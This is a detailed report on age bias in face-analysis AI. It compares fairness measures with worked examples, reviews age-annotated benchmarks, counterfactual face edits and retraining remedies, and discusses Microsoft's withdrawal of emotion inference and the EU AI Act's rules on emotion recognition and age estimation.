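Researchers have several measures of fairness, and a system can do well on some and badly on others. Measures that compare a system's answers with the correct ones suit tasks such as face recognition. They work badly for judgements of attractiveness, where the "correct" answers are opinions that may favour the young. For these judgements, researchers can compare how often a system selects people of different ages, or make a face look older and see whether the system's score changes.

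### Six measures

In the formulas below, D is the system's decision about a person (1 if it selects them), Y is the person's label (1 if they qualify), and P is the share of an age group for whom the statement is true.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | P(D = Y) for younger people minus P(D = Y) for older people | Is the system right equally often? |
| Worst-group accuracy | The lowest P(D = Y) in any group | How good is it for the group it serves worst? |
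| Demographic parity | P(D = 1) is equal across groups | Does it select the same share of each group? |
| Equal opportunity | P(D = 1 given Y = 1) is equal across groups | Does it find the same share of those who qualify? |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and P(D = 1 given Y = 0) is also equal | Does it also wrongly select the same share of those who don't? |
| Calibration by age | P(Y = 1 given a score of s) equals s in every group | Does a score mean the same thing at every age? |

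*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) describes a weaker version of calibration for systems that give only a yes or no. A system meets it if its "yes" answers are right equally often in each group, and so are its "no" answers.

Some studies reduce equalised odds to a single number, the average of the group differences in true-positive and false-positive rates. This average can mislead because opposite differences cancel out. It would be zero if, compared with younger people, a system selected qualified older people 10 percentage points less often and unqualified older people 10 points more often. *FairBalance* (2021) therefore also reports the difference in true-positive rates alone, and equalised odds holds only if both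 numbers are zero.

### A system that is fair by one measure and unfair by another

Suppose annotators label 500 of 1,000 young people attractive, but 250 of 1,000 older people. A system selects 80% of those labelled attractive in each group and nobody else, so it selects 400 young people and 200 older ones.

| | Young | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Share selected | 40% | 20% |
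| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Selected people who were labelled attractive | 100% | 100% |
| Rejected people who were labelled attractive | 17% | 6% |

The system satisfies equalised odds and is slightly more accurate for older people. Yet it selects older people at half the rate of young people, a ratio of 0.5. *Breaking Bias*, a review of ageism in AI (Amundsen, 2025), treats 0.8 as the minimum.

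The difference comes entirely from the labels, which anyone using equalised odds has to accept as correct. Suppose a panel of older annotators would have called 400 of the older people attractive, including all 200 whom the system selected. By these labels, the system selected only 50% of the attractive older people, compared with 80% of the attractive young people. The same decisions now fail equal opportunity, and no formula can determine which panel was right.

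Equalising the selection rates would break equalised odds. If the system selected 400 older people, at least 150 of them would not be labelled attractive, so the false-positive rate would be at least 20% for older people and 0% for young people. If it instead selected only 200 young people, it would select at most 40% of the young people labelled attractive, compared with 80% of the older people with that label.

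Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. A system can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, for example by picking 400 older faces at random. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate system whenever the groups differ in the trait being judged. The second objection is decisive for questions of fact, since a pension check that judged equal shares of 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds to be over 60 would be useless. It is much weaker for attractiveness, because there are no facts about who is attractive.

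Withholding people's ages from the system would not help either. Hardt and colleagues point out that other features can reveal a characteristic the developer has left out, and a face usually reveals roughly how old someone is.

Calibration can conflict with equalised odds too. In the example, 17% of the rejected young people had been labelled attractive, compared with only 6% of the rejected older people, so a rejection implies a different chance of having that label in each group. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof that a score calibrated within each group does not, in general, satisfy equalised odds.

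Age estimation has a similar conflict. In the earlier example of the pull towards the average, the estimates were calibrated, but 75-year-olds received an average estimate of 68. As long as faces are imperfect signs of age, a developer can make estimates correct on average among people who are given the same estimate or among people of the same age, but not both.

### Differences and ratios

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) asked eight multimodal models questions about hiring, law and healthcare, each with a photograph of a face. It measured how often the models gave an unfavourable answer, such as "suspect", for each group, and took the largest difference between any two. For age, this difference averaged 1.6 percentage points in hiring, 1.2 in law and 2.1 in healthcare.

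A small difference between two groups' rates can be a large ratio. One model gave unfavourable healthcare answers for 0.1% of Asian people and 0.9% of Black people, a difference of 0.8 percentage points but a ratio of nine. Another model gave them for 46.2% of women and 58.0% of men, a difference of 11.8 points but a ratio of 1.3. Ratios are more informative for rare errors, such as false matches. For common errors, such as misread expressions, the difference is more useful because a care home can use it to estimate how many extra mistakes to expect.

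A model can also treat every group equally but badly. Llama 3.2 Vision gave a definite answer to 99% of the questions about roles or status that cannot be answered from a face, and this rate hardly varied between groups. Khazaie and colleagues therefore also measure "soundness", the share of answers that follow the facts in the question or, where the facts are missing, choose "Cannot tell". Soundness is a better test than demographic parity for questions such as whether someone looks like a criminal, because a model should not guess the answer for a person of any age.

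### Why age needs special care

Most tests divide people into a few age groups, and broad groups can hide how well a system works for the oldest people. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), a study of bias about healthcare workers, merged the nine age groups in the FairFace dataset into three and counted everyone aged 50 or over as "old". These invented results show how such a group can hide differences between the people in it.

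| Age | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 500 | 88% |
| 60–69 | 300 | 86% |
| 70–79 | 150 | 78% |
| 80 and over | 50 | 60% |
| Everyone aged 50 and over | 1,000 | 84.5% |

A care home would need the figures for people in their seventies and eighties, but the combined figure mostly reflects people in their fifties and sixties. Dividing the group by age leaves fewer photographs in each part, which makes each percentage less certain. The margin of error for a percentage is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of photographs. For the 50 photographs of the oldest people, that is about 14 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is usually larger if several photographs show the same person.

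Plotting a system's performance as a curve against age avoids arbitrary boundaries between age groups. For equal opportunity, a researcher would plot the true positive rate, P(D = 1 given Y = 1), at each age, with a band showing the uncertainty, and check whether the curve is flat. Hardt and colleagues' definition of equalised odds already covers continuous characteristics such as age.

Curves are most useful when a dataset has exact ages and plenty of people at each age, and when results may not change steadily with age. In the GRAS test by Malik and colleagues, one model assigned far fewer negative traits to people in their sixties than to people in their fifties. A single "50 and over" group or a straight line fitted to the results would have hidden this drop. Age groups still make sense when a decision depends on a fixed age, such as a pension at 60, or when the dataset records only age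 ranges.

*Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) warns that badly chosen groups can magnify bias in later analysis. *Fair Forests* (2017) provides some evidence for keeping age as a number instead of grouping it. Using credit and health data, it compared decision trees trained to be fair across a single age boundary with trees trained to be fair across all ages. The trees trained on all ages were fairer even at that single boundary, and accuracy changed by only 0.003. This result may not hold for networks trained on faces.

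Perceived age often replaces chronological age. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), the ages in FairFace are majority votes among three annotators. GRAS takes its age results from FairFace, so the people in its "sixties" group are people who looked that age. Grouping people by looks puts the most wrinkled faces in the oldest group. If wrinkles cause errors, this will make the gap in error rates between age groups larger than it would be if people were grouped by date of birth. Random mistakes in the annotators' guesses would make the gap smaller.

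Software that sorts people by age also puts some of them in the wrong group. Wei and colleagues found that FairFace's classifier mostly confuses neighbouring age groups, so narrower groups would probably contain more misplaced people. Perceived age is reasonable for studying a model's age preference, because the model can respond only to how old someone looks, but researchers need dates of birth to study a system that checks whether people are old enough for a pension.

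An average for all older people can hide poor results for older women. If a system is right for 90% of 700 older men and 70% of 300 older women, its accuracy for older people is 84%. If it is right for 88% of young people of both sexes, the age gap appears to be 4 points, although the gap for older women is 18 points. Opposite effects can also cancel out. In the First Impressions clips, annotators tended to favour older-looking men and younger-looking women, so a combined result might show no age preference.

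Worst-group accuracy would reveal the 70% accuracy if the researchers divided people by both age and sex. But it exaggerates problems when there are many small groups. If a system were 80% accurate for each of 20 groups, with 50 photographs per group, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 69% by chance alone.

### Benchmarks that record age

The most carefully collected recent benchmark is Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), introduced in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. All of them consented and reported their own ages, which ranged from 18 to 75.

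The researchers tested existing models on eight tasks, including face detection and checking whether two photographs show the same person. The groups for whom the models did worst were more often aged 50 and over, and those for whom they did best were more often aged 18 to 29, though this varied between models and tasks.

FHIBE's detailed labels can also help explain a gap in performance. Models that divide a face into parts such as skin and hair did worse on older people, and Xiang and colleagues traced much of this to grey or white facial hair. A developer could therefore work on how the model handles such hair, rather than treating age as the problem.

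The benchmark is weaker for the oldest people. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, acknowledge that older groups are under-represented and that nobody could verify the stated ages. Dividing people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine photographs. If a system were right for seven of nine, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 40% to 97%. Xiang and colleagues sensibly compared only groups with at least ten people, but this probably excluded more than half of these groups.

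The other recent benchmarks have similar limits.

| Benchmark | Source of ages | Oldest people | Size of oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | The people themselves | 75 | Under-represented |
| FairLens | Labels from UTKFace | 65 | 110 of 1,505 photographs |
| GRAS | Annotators' impressions | 69 | About 714 of 3,570 photographs |
| StylisticBias | Instructions to an image generator | "Elderly", with no exact age | One of three age groups among 500 invented people |

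FairLens reports no margins of error. If a model gave an unfavourable answer for 10% of the 110 "seniors" in FairLens on one question, the margin would be about 6 percentage points, nearly three times the largest average difference between age groups. Averaging over many questions narrows the margin, but by less than the number of questions suggests, because every question uses the same people.

Amundsen also examined AI-Face, a collection of more than a million real and artificial faces, and found that fewer than 10% showed older adults. Amundsen applied the 0.8 limit to the numbers of people in the dataset, but the limit normally applies to selection rates, so here it measures under-representation rather than unfair decisions. Amundsen accepts that under-representation does not automatically lead to biased results.

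Larger samples of older people would be expensive but affordable. Sony paid data vendors nearly $308,500 for 28,703 photographs and kept only some of them, so each one it kept cost about $30. At that price, 2,000 usable photographs of people over 75 would cost about $60,000, plus legal work and checking. Recruiting people of that age online might cost more.

### Changing the age of one face

All the measures so far compare different people, who may differ in more than age. Hardt and colleagues prove that measures based only on groups, labels and decisions cannot always distinguish between situations with different causes. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of smiling. If younger people smile more in photographs and a model rates smiling faces as warmer, its ratings will seem to favour younger people.

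A controlled edit avoids this by changing a face's apparent age and keeping everything else the same. The effect of age is then the average, over many faces, of

score of the older version − score of the younger version

Hausladen and colleagues used 18,000 images of 600 artificial faces, edited to vary in age, smile, lighting or pose. Human raters had checked that the edits worked and did not seem to change who the person was. The researchers measured how closely CLIP, a model that matches images with text, associated each face with words such as "friendly".

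Changing a face's smile affected CLIP's associations more than changing its age did, and changing the lighting affected them about as much as changing the age. Researchers who ignore smiles and lighting could therefore easily mistake their effects for an age preference. But the ranking depends on how large each edit was, so a bigger change in age might have had more effect than the smile. The comparison also measured only how much the associations changed, not whether older faces fared worse.

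Later tests use better models and more realistic pictures but do not edit age. Kolli and colleagues edited hair, clothes and other features, but their young and elderly people were different individuals. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 48 real photographs of people at work and ten edited versions of each, which differed only in race and sex. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to choose between two versions, they repeated the question with the order swapped and discarded inconsistent answers. Their method would also work for age, which they deliberately kept roughly constant.

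The main weakness of such a test would be the editing software. A program asked to make someone look 80 might also add glasses, change the expression or make the clothes drabber. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editing models on changes to hair, accessories and pose. The models made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions, and almost all the models made more of these changes to old faces than to young ones. The study did not test ageing edits, and the "old" group in one of its two datasets was only eight celebrities aged 50 to 60.

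If ageing edits have the same problem, making an older face young will cause more accidental changes than making a young face old. Grondhuis and colleagues' experiment with FaceApp may be an example, because people found the rejuvenated faces harder to read than the originals. Researchers can reduce the problem by editing in both directions and asking people to check the results. They could also make a small edit that doesn't change apparent age, to measure how much editing itself affects the score.

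Even with better editing software, researchers would have to decide what to keep the same when changing a face's apparent age. Wrinkles and sagging skin can make a resting face look sad. Removing this impression would remove part of the effect of ageing, but leaving it in would make it harder to tell whether age or apparent sadness had affected a model's output. Researchers could test both versions and report the difference.

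### Which measure suits which task?

The choice of fairness measure depends mainly on whether a correct answer exists and how much harm each kind of error does. In face recognition, for example, equalised odds means that older and younger people have the same rates of false matches and false non-matches at the threshold the operator uses. Where impostors are rare, equal rates of false non-matches may be enough.

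| Task | Most useful measures | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | Share of faces found at each age | Photographs of older people may be of different quality |
| Face recognition | False matches and false non-matches by age and sex | A separate threshold for each group can hide a gap |
| Expression recognition | True-positive rate for each expression, and calibration if staff see confidence scores | High overall accuracy can hide misread resting faces |
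| Age estimation | Curves of signed and absolute error by chronological age | Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a signed average |
| Attractiveness scores | Selection rates and controlled edits | Equalised odds carries over any preference in the labels |
| Judgements of character | Share of "Cannot tell" answers, and controlled edits | Variation strength shows the size of a difference but not its direction |

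## Which remedies have been tried, and what does the law add?

Retraining can make software noticeably better at reading expressions on older faces, sometimes with almost no loss of accuracy for other age groups. There is little evidence for other technical remedies, and none of them removes an age preference that comes from the labels. A company can instead stop offering software that makes a particular judgement about faces, as Microsoft has partly done, or the law can restrict such software. EU law now bans some software that infers emotions but regulates age estimation much more lightly.

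### Balancing, augmenting and correcting

Chu and colleagues found eight studies that tried to reduce age bias, six on faces, one on hands and one on brain scans. Four teams balanced their data by evening out the number of examples at each age. Three augmented it by making new examples from the ones they had. Two changed the algorithm itself, including one team that had already tried balancing.

Balancing a dataset by age helps only the age groups that gain pictures. Zou and colleagues wanted to improve age estimates from FG-NET, a set of photographs in which 87% of the people are 30 or younger. They added pictures from Wikipedia, especially of people in their forties and fifties, and the errors for those groups fell to about the level for people in their twenties and thirties. But they added hardly any pictures of people over 60, and the average error was still about 17 years for people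 in their sixties and 30 years for people in their seventies, compared with less than 10 for everyone younger.

Balancing can also mean discarding data. Liang and colleagues had brain scans of 2,026 people, too many of them under 40, and kept 782 that were spread more evenly by age. The average error of their age estimates rose from 6.8 to 8.0 years, and the tendency to underestimate older people's ages was just as strong. A more even sample changes the average that estimates lean towards, but it does not make a scan a more reliable sign of age.

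The same team had more success correcting the estimates with a straight-line formula fitted to the errors. Such a correction can increase the typical error across the whole population, as the earlier example of the pull towards the average shows. In that example, 75-year-olds received an average estimate of 68, which is 28 years above the average age of 40. Dividing an estimate's distance from 40 by 0.8 undoes the pull, since 40 + 28 / 0.8 = 75. The typical error for 75-year-olds falls from 9.5 years to 8, but it rises from 6.4 to 8 for 40-year-olds and from 7.2 to 8 for the whole population.

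For a pension check at 60, this correction has the same effect as lowering the cut-off on the original estimates to 56. More genuine claimants would pass, and so would more people who are too young. The correction makes the average estimate fair to older people but gives the software no new information about them.

It is unclear how much older people benefited from some of the reported gains. Smith and Ricanek randomly cropped and tinted their training photographs, and the average error of their age estimates fell from 4.6 years to 4.2. Chu and colleagues give separate results for men and women but none for older people, so younger people may have benefited most. Another team reduced its average error from 13.6 years to 12.1. Chu and colleagues question whether improvements of this size matter in practice, and a 12-year error would be too large for a pension check.

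Jung and colleagues assembled 100 celebrity portraits, about a third of them of people over 55, and found that commercial software underestimated the ages by 15.2 years on average. A balanced test like this can reveal a bias but cannot correct it. The 15.2-year figure may be too high for ordinary people, because celebrities often look young for their age.

### Making older faces count for more

Gaya-Morey and colleagues ran the most detailed test of remedies for expression software. They tried three methods on three networks: MobileNetV3, which has 5.5 million weights, and Swin and ConvNeXt, which have about 88 million each. They trained every version on 257,168 photographs from AffectNet and estimated the subjects' ages with MiVOLO, a program with an average error of about five years. That is accurate enough to separate most 75-year-olds from most 40-year-olds, but it probably puts some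 people in their early sixties in the wrong age group.

The simplest method, age-weighted loss, makes errors on rare kinds of face count for more during training. The weight of each photograph is

weight = size of the smallest group / size of this photograph's group

where a group is a combination of expression and age, such as "happy adults". Suppose there are 60,000 happy adults and 300 disgusted older people, and no group is smaller. Each disgusted older face then has a weight of 1 and each happy adult face a weight of 0.005, so one of the former counts as much as 200 of the latter. Every group has the same total influence. The untreated networks already had weights for expression, so the comparison shows the effect of adding age.

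Multi-task learning trains the network to estimate a person's age as well as their expression. Both estimates use the same features, so training pushes the network to encode signs of ageing, which it can then use when estimating the expression. The other method, multi-modal input, gives the network the person's age as an extra number just before the final layer. The disadvantage is that a person or another program must supply an age whenever the software is in use.

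The researchers gave each version an F1 score, which is high only if the software finds most of the faces that show an expression and is usually right when it reports that expression. The table shows the average score over six expressions, multiplied by 100.

| Method and network | People aged 60 and over, before and after | Change for adults under 60 | Change for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-weighted loss, MobileNetV3 | 73.3 → 76.2 | −2.7 | −2.1 |
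| Age-weighted loss, Swin | 75.4 → 80.4 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| Age-weighted loss, ConvNeXt | 75.3 → 81.4 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Multi-task learning, MobileNetV3 | 73.3 → 78.0 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Multi-task learning, Swin | 75.4 → 75.1 | +1.0 | +3.7 |
| Multi-task learning, ConvNeXt | 75.3 → 79.4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Multi-modal input, MobileNetV3 | 73.3 → 78.6 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| Multi-modal input, Swin | 75.4 → 78.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
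| Multi-modal input, ConvNeXt | 75.3 → 79.8 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

Scores for older people improved by 3 to 6 points in eight of the nine cases. The losses were mainly in the small network, which got worse at reading both adults and children with every method. The larger networks never lost more than about 1 point for either group. Perhaps a small network has too little capacity to learn about older faces without getting worse on other age groups, but one small network is not enough to show this.

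A smaller age gap can reflect better results for older people, worse results for adults, or both. Age-weighted loss reduced the gap between the two groups from 9.2 points to 3.8 in ConvNeXt, almost entirely by improving results for older people. In MobileNetV3 it reduced the gap from 9.8 points to 4.2, but nearly half of that reduction came from worse results for adults. A buyer who saw only the gaps would think the two models had improved about equally.

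Weighting alone also worked better than the two more elaborate methods on the two larger networks. Both of those methods included age weights too, so some or all of their gains may come from the weights. MobileNetV3 was the only network where adding age information produced a higher score for older people than weighting alone did.

### What improved, and why

The largest gain was on older people's resting faces, which the untreated networks often labelled sad or angry. ConvNeXt with age-weighted loss made this mistake much less often and confused sadness with disgust less, but it did slightly worse on older people's fear, disgust and anger. In a care home, that would mean fewer false reports of distress but perhaps a few more missed cases. Swin kept or slightly improved its scores on those three expressions.

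This drop in errors suggests that at least part of the problem is that AffectNet has too few neutral older faces. Age-weighted loss uses the same photographs and labels, so if most of the labels on those faces were wrong, giving them more weight should have taught the network the annotators' mistake more thoroughly. Some labels could still be wrong, and correcting them might reduce the errors further.

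Gaya-Morey and colleagues explain the improvement differently, using saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. After retraining, ConvNeXt relied more on the brows and the corners of the mouth to identify sadness in older people, which may explain why it got better at recognizing sadness. But the maps do not explain the largest improvement, which was in recognizing neutral faces, because the map for those faces hardly changed.

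All the test photographs of older people come from FACES, while those of adults come from five datasets, so part of the remaining gap could reflect differences between the collections. The choice of training data may also matter more than the remedy. Gaya-Morey and colleagues compare their results with those of Huang and colleagues, who trained a network on RAF-DB and adapted its features to different age groups. Huang's method raised accuracy on older people in FACES from 57.9% to 67.8%. That gain was larger than Gaya-Morey's, but the result was still below the scores of the untreated AffectNet networks. The comparison is rough because the networks and measures differ.

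Retraining a whole network requires the original photographs and a lot of computing. Refitting only the last layer, as Wang did, takes much less computing, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same model and test.

Other researchers have tried to remove signs of age from a network's features instead of adding them. Gaya-Morey and colleagues think this may suit hiring or insurance, where age should not affect the decision, but not expression recognition, where the software has to account for wrinkles to be equally accurate across ages. Information about a person's age can help close an error gap, but it also allows a model with an age preference to act on it. None of the three methods would remove such a preference, because they don't change the labels.

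### Artificial older faces

Developers who lack pictures of older people can generate them. In a study included in Chu's review, Georgopoulos and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to change the age of a face. One part of such a network produces pictures, the other distinguishes them from real photographs, and each improves by training against the other. The researchers divided people into four age groups: 30 and under, 31 to 40, 41 to 50, and 51 and over. They then made a version of every photograph for each of the three groups the person did not belong to, which made the dataset four times as large and much more even in age.

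The generated faces looked about the right age, with an average error of 1.0 to 1.7 years for the two oldest groups. However, the results Chu and colleagues report concern the variety and balance of the pictures, and do not show that software trained on them treats older people better. The oldest group also starts at 51, so a program could fill it with people who look 55, and the set would appear perfectly balanced even with no 80-year-olds.

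Artificial faces could also spread stereotypes. A program that learns what old age looks like from the few older people in its training photographs may give every older face the same white hair and deep wrinkles. The image generators described earlier also produce older, less attractive people when users ask for negative emotions. If a developer used such a generator to make "sad" and "happy" faces for training, age would become a clue to sadness, which is the error the developer wanted to correct. The developer could avoid this by specifying the same mix of ages for every expression and checking the results.

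Ageing a real photograph is safer in that respect, because the person and the expression stay the same. But an aged photograph of a 25-year-old combines wrinkled skin with young muscles, as in Grondhuis and colleagues' experiment. Such pictures might teach a network that wrinkles on a resting face do not mean sadness, but would probably teach it less about how an 80-year-old's face moves in fear or anger. A developer could check this by training one network on aged photographs and another on the same number of real older faces, then testing both on real people.

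### Microsoft's withdrawal

In June 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would stop offering software that inferred emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. The software closed to new customers on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft made an exception for its own tools for people with disabilities, such as Seeing AI.

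Microsoft has kept to this for emotion but only partly for age. *Face detection, attributes, and input data*, its current guide for customers, lists emotion and gender as retired, and age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup as "limited". Microsoft invites customers with a responsible use for the limited attributes to email the team.

The service still detects faces and reports the angle of the head, accessories such as glasses and masks, and whether anything covers the face. It also reports blur, exposure, visual noise and whether a picture is good enough for recognition. These quality checks could indirectly help older people, because the age gap in face detection appeared in damaged photographs, and a clear warning lets someone retake the picture. Microsoft said in 2022 that customers would not need to apply for basic face detection, but it now restricts the whole service to customers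 and partners it manages directly.

Microsoft said it made the withdrawal partly because experts do not agree on what an emotion is, and because the link between a person's expression and feelings varies between situations, regions and groups of people. It also cited the danger of misuse, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. More pictures of older people would not solve the scientific problem, because a system could identify every expression in FACES correctly and still be wrong about how a care home resident feels.

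Another argument for withdrawing attractiveness and character scores is that these judgements have no correct answer. Developers therefore cannot meaningfully improve their accuracy for older people, and declining to provide them may be the only complete remedy. But one company's decision has a limited effect, because anyone can download an expression classifier or put the same questions to a multimodal model.

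The main argument against withdrawing the software is that some older people need others to read their faces. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to say that they are in pain, and busy staff may not notice. This is a good reason to keep pain-assessment apps such as PainChek, but a weaker reason to keep general emotion software, which produces false reports of distress.

Research on pain also shows the value of collecting pictures from the people a system is meant for. Taati and colleagues photographed 86 people aged 65 and over, 42 of whom had dementia, while a physiotherapist guided them through exercises to find painful positions. The researchers trained programs to locate points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth, using pictures of the healthy participants, and then adjusted the programs with pictures of the participants with dementia. For one type of program, the share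 of pictures with an error below 5% rose from 87% to 91%. A neural network stayed at about 90%, however many pictures the researchers added. Locating these points is the first step in detecting pain, so errors there would affect every later step.

Case-by-case approval, which Microsoft now uses for age, seems a reasonable compromise. It would protect older people better if approval depended on both a worthy purpose and test results for people of the relevant age.

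### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates software according to its use. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. One of the Act's explanatory notes limits this exception to products sold strictly for those purposes, such as therapy. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces both texts.

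Sources disagree about when authorities could begin to enforce the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025, while a European Commission report gives August 2026, and both dates have passed. *Red Lines* also reports that about a year after the ban began, nobody had announced any action.

The EU AI Act's ban on reading emotions at work protects a care home's staff but probably not its residents. The European Commission's page of examples, *Biometrics*, classes software that reads the emotions of a call centre's customers as high-risk, meaning it is legal but subject to extra duties. Software that reads residents' emotions would presumably be high-risk too. The Act's list of high-risk uses, *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes all emotion recognition that the law permits.

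The high-risk duties include looking for and correcting biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. An amendment has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the same new date and reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

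The European Commission's *Article 50* already requires organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (sorting people by features of their body or behaviour) to tell the people exposed to it. The Commission gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. The law firm William Fry notes that the duty covers these systems whether or not they are high-risk. The notice must be clear and accessible, but a resident with dementia may not understand it or be able to object.

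The Act is much more lenient about age estimation. Biometric categorisation is high-risk only when it concerns sensitive or protected characteristics. The Commission does not consider age one of them, because EU data protection law does not list it as a special category. Software that estimates age to keep children away from gambling or tobacco is therefore not high-risk. The same software can become high-risk if it is used for another purpose on the Act's high-risk list. For example, a public authority that used estimated age to decide who qualifies for a benefit would probably have to meet the extra duties for high-risk systems.

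| Use of face analysis | Treatment under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the emotions of employees or students | Illegal, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Reading the emotions of care home residents | Probably high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Scoring the faces of job applicants | High-risk as a recruitment tool, and illegal if it infers emotions at work | 2 December 2027 for the high-risk duties |
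| Estimating age for an essential public benefit | Probably high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Estimating age before a sale of tobacco | Not high-risk | – |
| Detecting pain | Not emotion recognition | – |

The last row follows from the Commission's view that pain and fatigue are physical states rather than emotions. This benefits apps such as PainChek, though they may still have to meet the rules for medical products. The Commission also says that merely observing a smile is not emotion recognition. A program that reports "corners of the mouth down" could therefore avoid rules that would apply if it reported "sad", even if it made the same errors on older faces. These examples are guidance, and a court could interpret the Act differently.

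The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lets more developers and users of AI process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect or correct bias. Age was never in that category, so developers did not need this exception to record people's ages. The change matters more for tests that combine age with sensitive data, such as checking whether a system fails older women of one ethnic group.

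### Age discrimination at work

Employment law concerns how an employer treats people, regardless of whether a system is accurate. The US Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over. An EU directive from 2000 bans age discrimination at work against people of any age, but allows employers to justify some differences in treatment.

Both laws cover deliberate discrimination and can also cover a neutral practice that puts older people at a disadvantage. The second kind of case is more relevant to face analysis, since few employers would ask a program to reject older applicants. Suppose a company ranks applicants by how "energetic" they look on video, and people over 50 score lower. The company might have to show that the score serves a legitimate purpose, which would be difficult if the score is unrelated to how well someone does the job. American courts have disagreed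 about whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring this kind of claim.

These laws therefore cover age preferences that accuracy tests miss. An older applicant has to prove only that an attractiveness score led to unlawful treatment, not that the score was wrong. This is hard to discover because applicants rarely see their own scores, let alone other people's. *Mobley v. Workday*, a prominent American lawsuit that alleges age discrimination by hiring software, concerns application screening, not face analysis.

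### Which official recommendations could anyone test?

The World Health Organization's 2022 policy brief on ageism in AI for health recommends that developers design AI with older people, employ people of different ages and collect data that include older people. It also recommends that older people be able to contest decisions. *Exploring digital ageism in relation to older people*, a literature review by OB3 Research for the Older People's Commissioner for Wales, calls for "age-aware audits", openness about how algorithms reach decisions, and public purchasing rules that favour technology older people can use.

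The review also says that face recognition and emotion detection are less accurate for older adults. This is true of emotion detection, but for face recognition it is too general to guide a buyer. False matches are more common for older people, while false non-matches are often more common for younger people, and an audit that combined the two types of error could miss both problems.

Some of the recommendations are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a developer has published results by age, how many people over 75 were in a dataset, or whether there is a way to appeal. Records can also show whether older people took part in the design, but taking part could mean anything from choosing the product's purpose to attending one meeting. An "age-aware audit" is not yet defined well enough to pass or fail, because the term doesn't specify the ages, the kind of error or the acceptable limit.

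Public purchasing rules could supply those details. For example, a health authority could buy expression software only if an independent test of at least 200 people aged 75 or over shows that it reports sadness or anger on no more than 10% of resting faces. With 200 people and one photograph each, a measured rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The AffectNet models that Wang tested would clearly fail, because they reported sadness or anger on most older people's resting faces.
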